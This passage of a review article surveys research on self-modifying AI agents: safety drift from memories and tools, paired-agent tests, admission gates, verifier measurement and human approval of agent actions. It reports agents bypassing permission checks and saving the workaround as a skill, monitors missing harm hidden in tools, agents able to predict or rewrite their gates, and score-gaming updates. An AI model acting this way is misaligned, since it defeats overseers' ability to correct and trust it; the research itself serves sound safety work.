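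The longest run lasted more than 800 steps, with an agent built on Qwen3-32B doing harmless web tasks. Its attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%, a difference of roughly twenty of the 657 cases. Zhao and colleagues describe the change as gradual, compounding erosion, but three measurements from one run of one model are weak evidence for that. The run is better evidence that the agent didn't recover. In the household tests, too, attack success rose early and then levelled off without returning to its starting point.

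The researchers also added experience from 50 harmful tasks. When the agent had stored its own refusals of those tasks, attack success rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. If an operator scored the agent only on completed tasks, those refusals would count as failures, and updates based on that score would tend to discard the memories that kept the agent safe.

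### Tracing a failure to an earlier update

A regulator can't use average results from before and after self-modification to determine whether a particular agent's updates caused a particular harm. Agents vary from one run to the next, and the unmodified agent might have made the same mistake. To address this, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, ran agents in pairs, giving both the same tasks but allowing only one to update itself.

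The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances, health records and other files. In each of 48 sequences, the assistant first does ordinary jobs that reward efficiency or completeness. Depending on the sequence, it may revise its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switch updating off and give it tasks in which the new habit could do harm, such as passing on private details to someone who doesn't need them. Every task has a safe solution. If the updated assistant fails and its twin does not, an AI judge assesses whether an earlier update caused the failure.

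In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if the caller asked, when it should have done so by default. Other updates extended a rule that suited one job to "all future" jobs, and that rule then took priority over a safety notice at the top of the instructions.

Updated assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their twins failed none. The twins' score was zero because of the method, in which an automated search rewrote each task up to five times, looking for a version that the updated assistant failed and its twin passed. The result shows that such failures exist, but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

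The full pool of tasks that the search generated gives a fairer comparison. In that pool, updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and their twins failed 833 (24%). Only the updated assistant failed in 514 cases, and only its twin failed in 242. This pool also comes from a search for failures, so the eight-point gap does not estimate the difference in everyday use. Self-updating did make failure more common on these tasks, but many of the failures would have happened without it.

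Das and colleagues also report that, in the final tests, updated assistants completed 340 of 720 tasks and their twins completed 257. That improvement is why a company would leave updating switched on, but it came with the extra failures.

Tools and skills caused failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for standing instructions and 37% for memory. The researchers built a monitor that reads the reasoning an assistant writes before it acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten of the harmful outputs that came from instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools, because an assistant can use a tool with a hidden defect without any sign of harm in its reasoning.

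The pairing shows only that self-updating as a whole caused a failure. To blame one particular update, the researchers would have needed a copy of the agent that lacked only that update. In the airline case, such a test could show that self-editing caused the boy to lose his seat, but showing that the line about duplicate bookings was responsible would take another run with only that line removed.

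### Newer models

Several members of the misevolution team repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven models for version 1.5 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Most of the models were as susceptible as the older ones. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies in none of ten customer-service cases without a history of past cases, and in all ten with one. Gemini 3 Pro did the same in medicine. In sales, most models gave unsafe replies in 40% to 80% of cases even without a history, so the increase there means less.

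Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe replies in any of the 40 cases, with or without a history, which suggests that memory, at least in this form, doesn't always make an agent unsafe. GPT-5.2 was also unaffected in the ten finance cases. In the tool test, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of cases, in the middle of the 24% to 56% range across models. Liu and colleagues report that every model scored zero before self-modification, but the measure counts only harm from reusing saved tools, which an agent without any can't cause.

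Reminders in the prompt again worked unevenly. One reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe replies in sales from ten out of ten to none, but all ten of its replies in customer service remained unsafe. Two other models did slightly worse in sales with the reminder than without it. In tests with malicious code from outside, a reminder reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the code from 86% to 3%, while the rate for Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller open model, stayed at 89%. An operator could not assume that a safeguard tested on one model would protect another, or even the same model in a different department.

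### Agents that learn from one another

The agents in these experiments mostly learned alone or from users. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of agents learning only from each other cannot simultaneously keep improving, stay isolated from people and remain safe.

Their argument represents human standards as a probability distribution π* over possible texts, with nearly all the probability on acceptable ones. At round t the agents have parameters Θₜ. They produce N texts, train on them and arrive at Θₜ₊₁. If the society is isolated, the next state depends only on the present one, and a standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

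I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I measures how much the agents' parameters reveal about human standards. That information can't grow without outside help. It could still stay level, so the argument needs a further step to show that it declines.

A refusal that an agent rarely needs could disappear over repeated rounds of training. If a certain kind of safe reply has probability p, the chance that it never appears among N texts is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a reply that appears on average once in a thousand texts, that chance is about 37% in a sample of a thousand. Wang and colleagues assume that behaviour without support in the sample, or in similar texts, then tends to become rarer, which makes it more likely to be missing from the next sample.

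This mechanism is plausible, and it fits the finding that harmless work offers few examples of stopping. But the claim of impossibility depends on the assumption about unsupported behaviour and on complete isolation. An airline's agent is not isolated, because it hears from customers all day and the airline can retest it at any time.

Wang and colleagues report that safety declined in two small closed systems built on the model Qwen3-8B. In one, an agent that sets questions and an agent that answers them train each other. In the other, agents keep memories of their conversations. They also collected examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism, added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation, and joked when one of them published a secret access key. These striking examples were selected without a count of ordinary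 conversations, and some are harmless. The agents that joked about the key also correctly advised replacing it. Moltbook is also a poor example of a closed society, since people can influence what their agents post.

Liu and colleagues got a contrasting result in a 48-hour experiment on the same network. Their agents used OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness that keeps an agent's core instructions in a file called SOUL. The agents could rewrite this file while reading and posting. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. Qwen3-32B followed the hidden instructions on six fewer pages than before, DeepSeek-V3.2 on three fewer, and the other two models on one fewer each.

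The likely reason is what the agents had been reading. Of the forum's 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety awareness, and Liu and colleagues suspect that people had steered the forum towards such topics. Resisting trickery is different from refusing harmful requests, so the result doesn't directly contradict the earlier ones, but it does suggest that the direction of drift depends on an agent's experience. The starting instructions also mattered, as agents that began with strict security rules rarely rewrote their files.

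These agents would have been hard to audit because they kept what they learned in six forms, including log files, program code, new documents and the SOUL file. The other forms were too difficult to reproduce, so the researchers tested only the effects of changes to the SOUL file.

### Layered mutability

If an agent can change in so many places, its supervisors have to decide where to look. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into five layers: what the model learned in its original training, the later training that shaped its values and refusals, the written description of its role, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights. The line in the airline agent's instructions belongs to the third layer, which Tallam calls self-narrative.

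Each layer gets four scores between 0 and 1. They are its rate of change (μ), how easily people can observe it (o), how easily they can reverse a change (r), and how strongly it influences the rest of the agent (c). Tallam combines them into a "governance load", g, a rough measure of how hard the layer is to supervise:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

The constant ε, set at 0.05, keeps the result from becoming extremely large when a layer is almost invisible. For memory, the result is 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.364 / 0.60, or about 0.61.

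| Layer | Load | Rate of change | Influence | Reversibility | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made weight changes | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Memory | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Later safety training | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Original training | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Self-narrative | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The self-narrative changes fastest but is the easiest part to oversee, because anyone can read it and restore the old version. A supervisor can also read a memory file, but can't easily tell which entries will affect a decision next month.

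Tallam presents the scores as illustrations, and nobody has measured them. The formula can still help compare safeguards. If people could observe memory perfectly, its load would fall from 0.61 to 0.35. If they could reverse it as easily as the self-narrative, its load would fall to 0.05. On these invented numbers, an operator would gain more from a reliable way to undo memories than from a better way to read them.

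The framework responds to the concern that many small changes, each reasonable, can add up to behaviour that nobody approved. An airline that reviews each edit separately would miss this cumulative effect. Tallam recommends periodically comparing the agent's behaviour with a baseline, and reviewing the agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes.

### Restoring the description without the memory

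An operator who finds a bad instruction will naturally restore the old one. But the agent may have stored notes while it was following the bad instruction, and those notes stay. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem, and measures it with a hysteresis ratio, the share of the change in behaviour that survives a partial restoration:

H = drift remaining after the restoration / (drift before it + ε)

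A ratio of 0 means restoring the visible layer brought back the old behaviour, and a ratio of 1 means it had no effect.

To test the idea, Tallam gave an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini a description that called for careful answers and openness about uncertainty. An edited version called for brief, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited version was in use, simulated users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent chose what to remember. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment.

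The agent initially scored 2.0 on the trait that the edit introduced, and 7.0 with the edited description and the memories. After the restoration it scored 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). Someone reading the agent's description would have expected a cautious assistant, but its answers were still fairly bold.

Tallam calls the evidence preliminary. It comes from five tasks Tallam wrote, one family of models and an AI judge from the same family. The memories also recorded users asking for quick, confident answers, and an agent's memory is meant to retain such preferences. The problem is that the operator thought the restoration had undone the change.

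A follow-up used small models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with ten tasks and no AI judge. It used a text-comparison model to estimate how far each answer had moved in meaning from the original answer. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. This time the memory held 50 generic technical questions and answers unrelated to the edit. Answers after the restoration were about as far from the originals as answers with the edit alone. Almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's wording, and the follow-up had no condition that could separate this from an effect of the memories. Tallam therefore concludes that something persists after a visible restoration, but leaves open whether memory is the cause.

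### From test agents to deployed ones

Together, the experiments are good evidence that an agent can lose safe habits without an adversary. Different teams found this with different models and methods, and the padding control and the paired assistants rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. The experiments are much less useful for estimating how often this happens, because the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, which most customers never make, and in some tests the researchers searched for failures or supplied the bad memories themselves.

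AI judges also scored most of the answers. Zhao and colleagues report that their judge agreed closely with human annotators, and Shao and colleagues used both a human and an AI judge for the written histories. A judge can still be consistently wrong about borderline cases such as an unrequested refund, which one company might consider a failure and another good service.

Deployed agents differ from the test agents in ways that could make drift either more or less common. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, treats it as an open question whether a safeguard that holds after one update will still hold after a long series of different ones. Most experiments changed one component at a time, whereas a commercial agent might gain memories, tools and new instructions in the same week. But a commercial operator can also filter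 requests, limit permissions and retest the agent, safeguards that the experiments mostly left out.

Another limit is that many of the results come from open models or from commercial ones that their makers have since replaced. SEABench tested some of the most recent models, and its failure rates ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 61% for Kimi K2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no failures in the memory test, which shows that models can differ completely on the same cases. None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which could do better or worse. A more capable model may recognise a bad lesson more often, but may also be better at carrying out a harmful task once it has accepted one.

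Even a count of failures in commercial use would not show how often self-modification caused them. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that both get around a permission check. One keeps no trace of the workaround, while the other saves it as a skill, scores well with it and reuses it, and a model later trained on that agent's work may learn to do the same. The two agents would look identical in a single incident report. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know which updates the agent had kept and how it had behaved before each one, information that the company running the agent would normally hold.

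## Experiments on gates that decide which changes an agent keeps

An operator can track which updates its agent has kept by sending every update through one admission gate. The agent may propose changes to itself, but the gate, which the agent cannot edit, determines which changes are kept. If the agent could rewrite the gate, its test cases or its records, it could approve its own proposals.

### Replaying old cases

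In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues put a gate around agents that could write new rules for themselves. The agents could not change the evaluator, the gate, the test cases or the record of approvals.

While an agent works, an evaluator scores its steps from 0 to 1 for progress and coherence. A half-finished task scores low, so the software ignores single low scores. It looks instead for a stall (ten steps without a real gain and a best score still under 0.5) or a drop of more than 0.15 from the best score so far. It then checks whether the agent picked the right tools and used them correctly. If this check confirms a failure, the software saves the session as a test case and posts a notice in a separate workspace. The agent can open the notice, study what went wrong and write a rule. For example, after deleting the wrong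 file, it might write "verify the target path before any destructive action".

The gate tests the new rule by rerunning up to three saved failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where the agent did well on at least some measures. The gate keeps the rule only if it raises the score it targets by at least 0.05 on at least one failure and doesn't lower any score on any replayed case by 0.05 or more.

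For the airline's line about duplicate bookings, the failures would be conversations with customers who had paid twice. A father and son with the same name would be an ideal protected case, but the line could pass if neither of the two protected cases involved a shared name.

Across 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. The 803 decisions that the gate made by replay were the most informative. In those, it kept 420 rules and rejected 383, and 211 of the rejected rules had improved their target but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only the target would have kept those 211 as well, about 50% more rules.

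The true number of harmful rules could be higher, because the gate checked only two protected cases at a time. Some of the 211 could be false alarms, since the researchers did not repeat the replays to see whether the verdicts held.

Replay isn't always possible. On one set of command-line tasks, it would have required rebuilding the whole task environment for each candidate rule, so the gate instead checked whether the failure became rarer over the next three sessions. This trial includes no protected cases, and it rejected no rules in four runs. Rules also take effect during the trial, so an airline using this method would be testing them on real passengers.

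Agents with the harness completed more of their work than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not run agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the gate. *EvoMoSkill* (2026), which describes a method for improving agents' skills, provides part of that comparison. Removing the limit on regressions from its acceptance test lowered final scores in all nine combinations of model and task, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. However, the self-healing harness raised total spending by 72%, and tasks took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

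Rules that pass the gate one at a time can still do harm together. In one run, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna started slightly ahead of its unmodified counterpart and finished slightly behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70, all approved by the gate. The rules may have competed for the model's attention or given conflicting advice, but the data don't show which. To catch such problems, Tayebati and colleagues had a second check that reruns all the saved cases under the full set of rules. It missed this decline because it flags only a drop of at least 0.05 on a single saved case, and the loss was smaller and spread over many tasks.

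### Measuring the verifier

A gate can't be better than the verdicts it relies on. During development, Tayebati and colleagues found that their AI judges were penalizing agents for reading the harness's notices, so they had to rewrite the judges' instructions.

Wang and Qi argue that an operator should measure a verifier before trusting it with a live agent. They define verifier strength, σ, as the verifier's agreement with a trusted reference on the same set of the agent's conversations. Let a be the number of good conversations that the verifier passes, b the bad ones it passes, c the good ones it fails and d the bad ones it fails. Then

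σ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Statisticians call this the Matthews correlation. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier whose verdicts carry no information about quality.

Wang and Qi applied it to 80 simulated airline conversations. Their reference was mainly a program that checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state. The program passed 38 conversations and failed 42. An AI judge passed 30 of the 38 good ones and 4 of the 42 bad ones, so

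σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70

The judge was right 85% of the time, but even a useless verifier can have high accuracy. If nine in ten conversations were good, a verifier that approved everything would be right 90% of the time but have a strength (σ) of 0. The judge's strength of 0.70 is a rough estimate, because all four of its wrong approvals came from the agent's four attempts at one task, and its eight wrong rejections came from two tasks. Allowing for this clustering, its strength could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.

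Researchers found that a gate on their own company's platform did not follow part of its instructions. Before the platform retrains a model, an AI judge scores how varied the training examples are, and it is supposed to lower the score if a few kinds of task dominate. In the company's configuration, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however lopsided the examples were. No error message appeared, and people had assumed the gate worked because it always produced a score.

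Of 37 configurations, nine gave the same score at every level of imbalance. All nine used the smallest of three judge models. Because 33 of the 37 configurations used that model, the count alone is weak evidence, but on identical inputs the two larger models' scores did change with imbalance.

An operator can easily catch this fault by deleting the information the judge is supposed to use and checking whether the score changes. Wang and Qi fixed the gate by replacing a general instruction with a numerical rule that capped the score at 0.10 if a single task supplied more than half of the examples. The judge then gave these lopsided sets a low score in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the old wording.

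The experiment couldn't confirm that a weaker verifier lets worse changes through, although this seems obvious. The researchers reversed a growing share of the reference's verdicts at random, then used the altered verdicts to choose among eight versions of the agent. As σ fell from 1 to about 0, the chosen version's success rate dropped from level with the best choice to 6.7 percentage points below it. With only 20 test tasks, chance could explain this trend, and a second set of tasks, in retail, showed none. The versions were also too similar for a bad choice to lower the success rate much, since the best was only 6.9 points better than the average. For now, the case for requiring a minimum σ rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

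### Undoing a change

Even a strong verifier will sometimes approve a bad change, so Wang and Qi also measure what they call recoverability, which covers whether undoing the change needs a new approval, how much of the old behaviour comes back, and how many outcomes the change altered while it was live. If the operator kept the old version, they can simply restore it. Otherwise someone has to reconstruct it, and the reconstruction has to pass the same gate that approved the bad change.

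They tested undoing edits to an agent's instructions with and without a saved copy of the originals. After they restored a saved copy, the agent got the same result as before the edits on 95% of tasks, the same rate at which two runs of the unmodified agent agreed. They then hid the old instructions and had an automated optimiser try to reverse the edits. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of a different set of tasks, where two runs of the original agreed on 98%. The gate refused all three attempts, so without a saved copy, the bad change would have stayed in place until a person stepped in.

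A saved copy may be less effective for an agent with a memory, a case that Tallam tested and Wang and Qi did not.

Restoring the old version also doesn't help customers the agent has already served. Wang and Qi deployed three approved changes, one at a time, and found that they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation between runs. Twenty successes became failures and 18 failures became successes, so an airline that tracked only its average success rate would have seen almost no change.

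### The autonomy rule at the airline

Wang and Qi combine the two measurements into a rule. A change may go live without human approval only if the operator has kept the old version and has measured σ at or above a chosen minimum. Strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other, because a strong verifier's rare mistakes become permanent if the old version is gone, and easy restoration with a weak verifier only lets the operator install and remove one bad change after another. When either measurement is missing, the platform blocks the change and records what is missing, so that a person can see why it is waiting.

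One proposed change is the line "confirm before any cancellation". The airline has saved its old instructions, and its judge has a measured σ of 0.70. The line takes effect automatically if the airline has set the minimum σ at 0.60, but waits for a person if the minimum is 0.80. A cautious airline would make it wait in both cases, because the judge's true σ could be as low as 0.36. If the supplier switches to a different judge model, the old measurement no longer applies, so every change waits until someone measures the new judge.

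Wang and Qi suggest that each operator decide how much lost performance it can accept, then find the lowest σ that keeps the loss within that limit. They do not recommend a particular minimum. In their own data, the strength below which verifiers started to do harm ranged from 0.41 to 0.56, depending on how many test runs they gave each candidate.

A single figure also doesn't show which mistakes a verifier makes. A second verifier, which compared the agent's actions with a list of correct ones, had a σ of 0.67, almost the same as the judge's. But it approved 21% of the bad conversations, about twice the judge's rate. Wang and Qi therefore suggest a separate limit on the rate of wrong approvals, since only those let bad changes through. To show that this rate is no higher than 5%, a verifier would have to reject bad work on about 59 separate tasks without a single mistake.

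The rule would treat the far more dangerous line "cancel duplicate bookings at once" in the same way, because both conditions concern the verifier and the saved copy, not what a line allows the agent to do. With a minimum of 0.60, the line would go live if the judge approved it, and the boy could lose his seat before anyone restored the old instructions.

An operator could address this by adding a condition. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends stricter tests for changes that affect high-impact tools than for changes to a read-only assistant. It also recommends staged releases, in which an update first runs alongside the old version without acting, or handles only a small share of customers. The airline could let its agent reword greetings freely but require a person's approval for any change that affects cancellations.

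### Changing only the harness

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, concludes that a regulated institution should let its agents change only their harness, meaning their instructions and workflow. Bank supervisors expect to see a named change with a cause, a test result and an approval. An edit to the harness can meet that expectation, but nobody can break down a model's retraining into named changes. An agent restricted in this way can't learn anything that instructions and workflow cannot express.

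He tested a gate for such changes in a simulation of credit screening. Each case has a name match, such as with a politician or someone in negative news coverage, and a chain of companies through which that person owns part of a business. The system flags or clears the case. At first it must flag people who hold at least 25% through the first company in the chain. Then the supervisor reinterprets the rule. In one version, only the effective stake counts, calculated by multiplying the stakes along the chain. Someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of the business has an effective stake of 20%, so the system should now clear them.

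After each reinterpretation, the old harness flags too many cases. In the simulation, analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they see nearly all the false alarms but very few of the misses. An agent that learns from visible errors can therefore appear to improve just by flagging fewer cases.

The gate tests each candidate change on past cases. To pass, a candidate must reduce the kind of error that prompted it by a statistically significant amount, and it may get wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current harness gets right. One candidate removed official designations as a reason to flag anyone. It eliminated 287 false alarms and added 4, which easily met the first condition. But it would have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions wrong, nearly 13%, so the gate rejected it. Later in the same run, the gate accepted a switch to the effective stake, which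 cut false alarms by 26 percentage points and made 0.31% of correct decisions wrong.

For comparison, Akhtyamov ran the same system with a much weaker check, which kept any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases.

| 90 runs with each check | Full gate | Visible errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes kept | 144 | 550 |
| Kept changes that were harmful | 0 | 309 |
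| Runs that ended with over 10% of true cases missed | 0 | 49 |

With the weaker check, the system in one scenario missed an average of 80% of the cases it should have flagged. Its false-alarm rate was as low as that of a perfectly updated system, so tracking false alarms alone would not have revealed the problem.

The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks because Akhtyamov audited the accepted changes on cases from the same history as the gate's test cases, with labels from the same rule. A change that passed one set would nearly always pass the other. The contrast between the two columns is more informative.

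The gate could also be too strict. In the hardest scenario, it blocked the correct change in five of ten runs because random errors in the simulation made the change appear to spoil more than 0.5% of cases, the gate's limit. Raising the limit to 1% solved the problem in all ten runs without letting any harmful change through.

People still have to decide what counts as a correct answer. When Akhtyamov left the old labels on the past cases, the gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including 470 that were exactly right, because a correct repair counts as a mistake under the old rule. Someone in the compliance department has to write the new interpretation as a program, which then relabels the past cases. If that person gets it wrong, the system will adapt to the wrong rule. But the rule is short, others can review it, and its author can answer for it. At the airline, someone would have to write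 down that two passengers with the same name on one flight are not necessarily a duplicate booking.

The agent in the simulation was a fixed program with a 2% random error rate, not a language model. Its proposals came from a random search through a short list of possible edits that included the right one. The experiment therefore tests whether a gate can pick good changes from a limited set. A language model can write any sentence as an edit, and a new sentence can fail in ways that a changed threshold can't.

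Akhtyamov's system writes each decision to a log before the change takes effect. Each record includes a hash of the previous record, which is a short code computed from that record's contents. If someone later alters, deletes or reorders a record, the hashes no longer match. The hashes matched for all 43,814 records from the experiments. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute every hash after a change, so an outside party should hold a copy of the latest hash.

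The log records who put each change into effect. In the simulation that was the gate's own service account, so a regulator who asked who had approved a change would get the name of a program. A real institution could add a human approval step, which Akhtyamov did not simulate. The log also can't guarantee that anyone can reproduce the agent's behaviour, because the company that hosts the model may update the model while the harness stays the same.

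### An agent that can predict the gate

None of these experiments included an agent that tried to get past its gate. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent won't try to, Wang and Qi exclude adversarial agents, and a random search has no strategy.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no fully automated gate can be perfect once candidates can take the gate into account. A perfect gate would always reach a decision, never accept a change that isn't an improvement, and never reject one that is. If such a gate existed, a candidate could run a copy of it on itself, then perform badly if the copy accepted it and well if the copy rejected it. The gate's decision about this candidate would be wrong either way. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Keeping its code secret makes such a candidate harder to build, but the agent can still learn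 to predict the gate from the gate's past decisions.

The theorem covers gates that must work for every possible program with no limit on running time, so it doesn't rule out useful gates for narrower purposes. If the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and gives each a fixed time, the trick fails because the candidate runs out of time before it can finish simulating the gate. The gate can then be perfect, but only with respect to the score it measures within the time limit.

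That score can rise while real performance falls, even if nobody is trying to cheat. For example, an agent might be able to solve all ten of its test tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task for it to count, but unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate accepts every update because each one raises the score. Moser and colleagues suggest an occasional test with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. Their theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, but that person may still decide badly.

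Several tests are better than one only if they catch different mistakes. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) puts this in a simple calculation. Let π be the share of proposals that are beneficial, G their average gain and L the average loss from the others. If a gate accepts beneficial proposals at rate α and harmful ones at rate β, the agent improves on average only when

παG > (1 − π)βL

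Suppose half of all proposed changes are good, and the gate accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If a good change improves the agent by 1 point and a bad one sets it back by 5, the accepted changes add an average of 0.4 points per proposal and remove 0.5, so the agent gets worse even though the gate rejects most bad changes. Now suppose a change must pass two tests, each of which wrongly accepts 20% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, only 4% of bad changes will pass both. If both tests miss the same bad changes, for example because neither includes cases with shared names, 20% will still pass.

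### Memory and the audit burden

Gates of this kind suit rules, which are short and few. An agent with a long memory may store thousands of notes, and a note that was correct when the agent wrote it can become wrong later. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call the result audit debt. Current systems check a stored lesson once at most, and each later use relies on that check even if circumstances have changed. For example, the airline's agent might learn that refunds under $50 need no approval and keep that note after the airline changes the policy. Ding and colleagues found no memory system that both records where each note came from and retests it under new conditions.

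Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, propose managing memory outside the agent, in a separate layer of software. In the version they built at IBM, each entry records the task and session that produced it and whether a person or an automatic process created it. The agent can search and add to the memory, but people inspect and merge entries through separate tools that the agent doesn't have. The system also logs which entries an agent consulted and whether it followed them, which would help an investigator trace a mistake, such as a bad cancellation, to a particular note.

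Jayaram and colleagues also want entries to have no influence on an agent until reviewers approve them, but they list this as future work. The self-healing harness is less strict, since it applies a rule during the rule's trial. In the experiment by Jayaram and colleagues, memory raised the share of tasks that an agent completed from 69.6% to 73.2%, but the experiment didn't test whether reviewers could find and remove a bad entry.

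Removing the entry may not be enough, because by the time someone finds it, the agent may have used it to write other notes, a tool or a new workflow. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that one successful attack proves a weakness, while a repair has to reach every place where the bad influence could resurface. They found little research on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad entry, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. Long-term evidence is scarce across the field. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* and found many controlled tests but much less evidence from sustained operation.

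### What weight updates would need

All three experiments tested changes to text or settings and did not change the model's weights. Tallam hypothesizes that retraining is more dangerous because it changes the model at the same level as safety training and could overwrite that training, which edits to instructions usually can't do. In the misevolution experiments, agents lost safe habits after self-training, but also after only reading their own notes.

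Retraining also makes earlier checks obsolete. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so after an update they describe, strictly speaking, a different model from the one in use.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate for weight updates to a small model that trains on problems it sets itself. A new version has to do significantly better than the current one on material it hasn't trained on. Its accuracy may fall by no more than 5 percentage points on the tests for any earlier release, and by no more than 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks. The last check confirms that the system serving users is running the new version. A check that hasn't been run counts as failed, and the operator can return to the previous release. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that retrains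 small models on data from live use, similarly tests each candidate on the previous version's test set and allows at most two regressions.

These checks mostly measure accuracy, so an airline would have to add its own tests of whether the retrained agent still refuses harmful requests. The airline would also need a verifier it could trust, but for weight updates Wang and Qi's platform has only a learned judge of the kind that returned 0.250 every time. The platform keeps the previous weights and could restore them quickly, but it requires a person to approve every weight update.

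## Studies of people who supervise agents

Leaving the final decision to a person helps only if that person notices a bad change, and the airline's shift supervisor had dozens of notices to read in a week. Researchers can measure how well supervisors spot bad changes by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many the supervisors catch.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on coding agents, recounts some similar research that psychologists did long before anyone built agents. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch for rare signals and found that their detection rate fell steeply within half an hour, an effect known as vigilance loss. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people who only supervise a machine lose the practice they need to take over when it fails. In a 1999 flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues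 gave some participants an automated aid that occasionally failed to raise an alert. Those participants missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for participants without the aid. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to assume all is well when it raises no alarm.

### Approving a plan

A person supervising an agent may check its plan, then its actions, then the finished work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the first two kinds of checking with 248 online participants. An assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each of six simulated errands, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights, and then followed it step by step. Three of the six plans had a flaw. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do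 neither.

Most participants trusted the flawed plans. In the groups that could not edit, only 3% to 21% of participants distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the errand and the group. In one flawed plan, the assistant put two currency exchanges into a single step. It could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of the exchanges. No participant got a correct result on this errand without editing, compared with 10% to 13% with editing.

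Editing also spoiled some good plans. The assistant's plan for setting an alarm was correct, and 95% of participants who left everything to the assistant got the right result, compared with 75% of those who could edit the plan but not correct the actions. Across all six errands, 54% of results were correct with no human involvement and 56% with involvement in both planning and execution, a difference too small to mean much.

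Of the 124 participants who could correct the assistant's actions, 114 did so at least once. They helped most with a trip to Japan, where letting them check each action raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. The assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and anyone who compared the two could see the mistake. But participants had to remember how the assistant executed its steps to notice the flaw in the currency plan.

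GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when the study appeared, and a current agent would write far fewer flawed plans. It is less clear whether people would be better at spotting the remaining flaws.

### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for permission before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on these requests, for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

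Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic classifier that runs separately from the agent blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have caught few more than the classifier alone.

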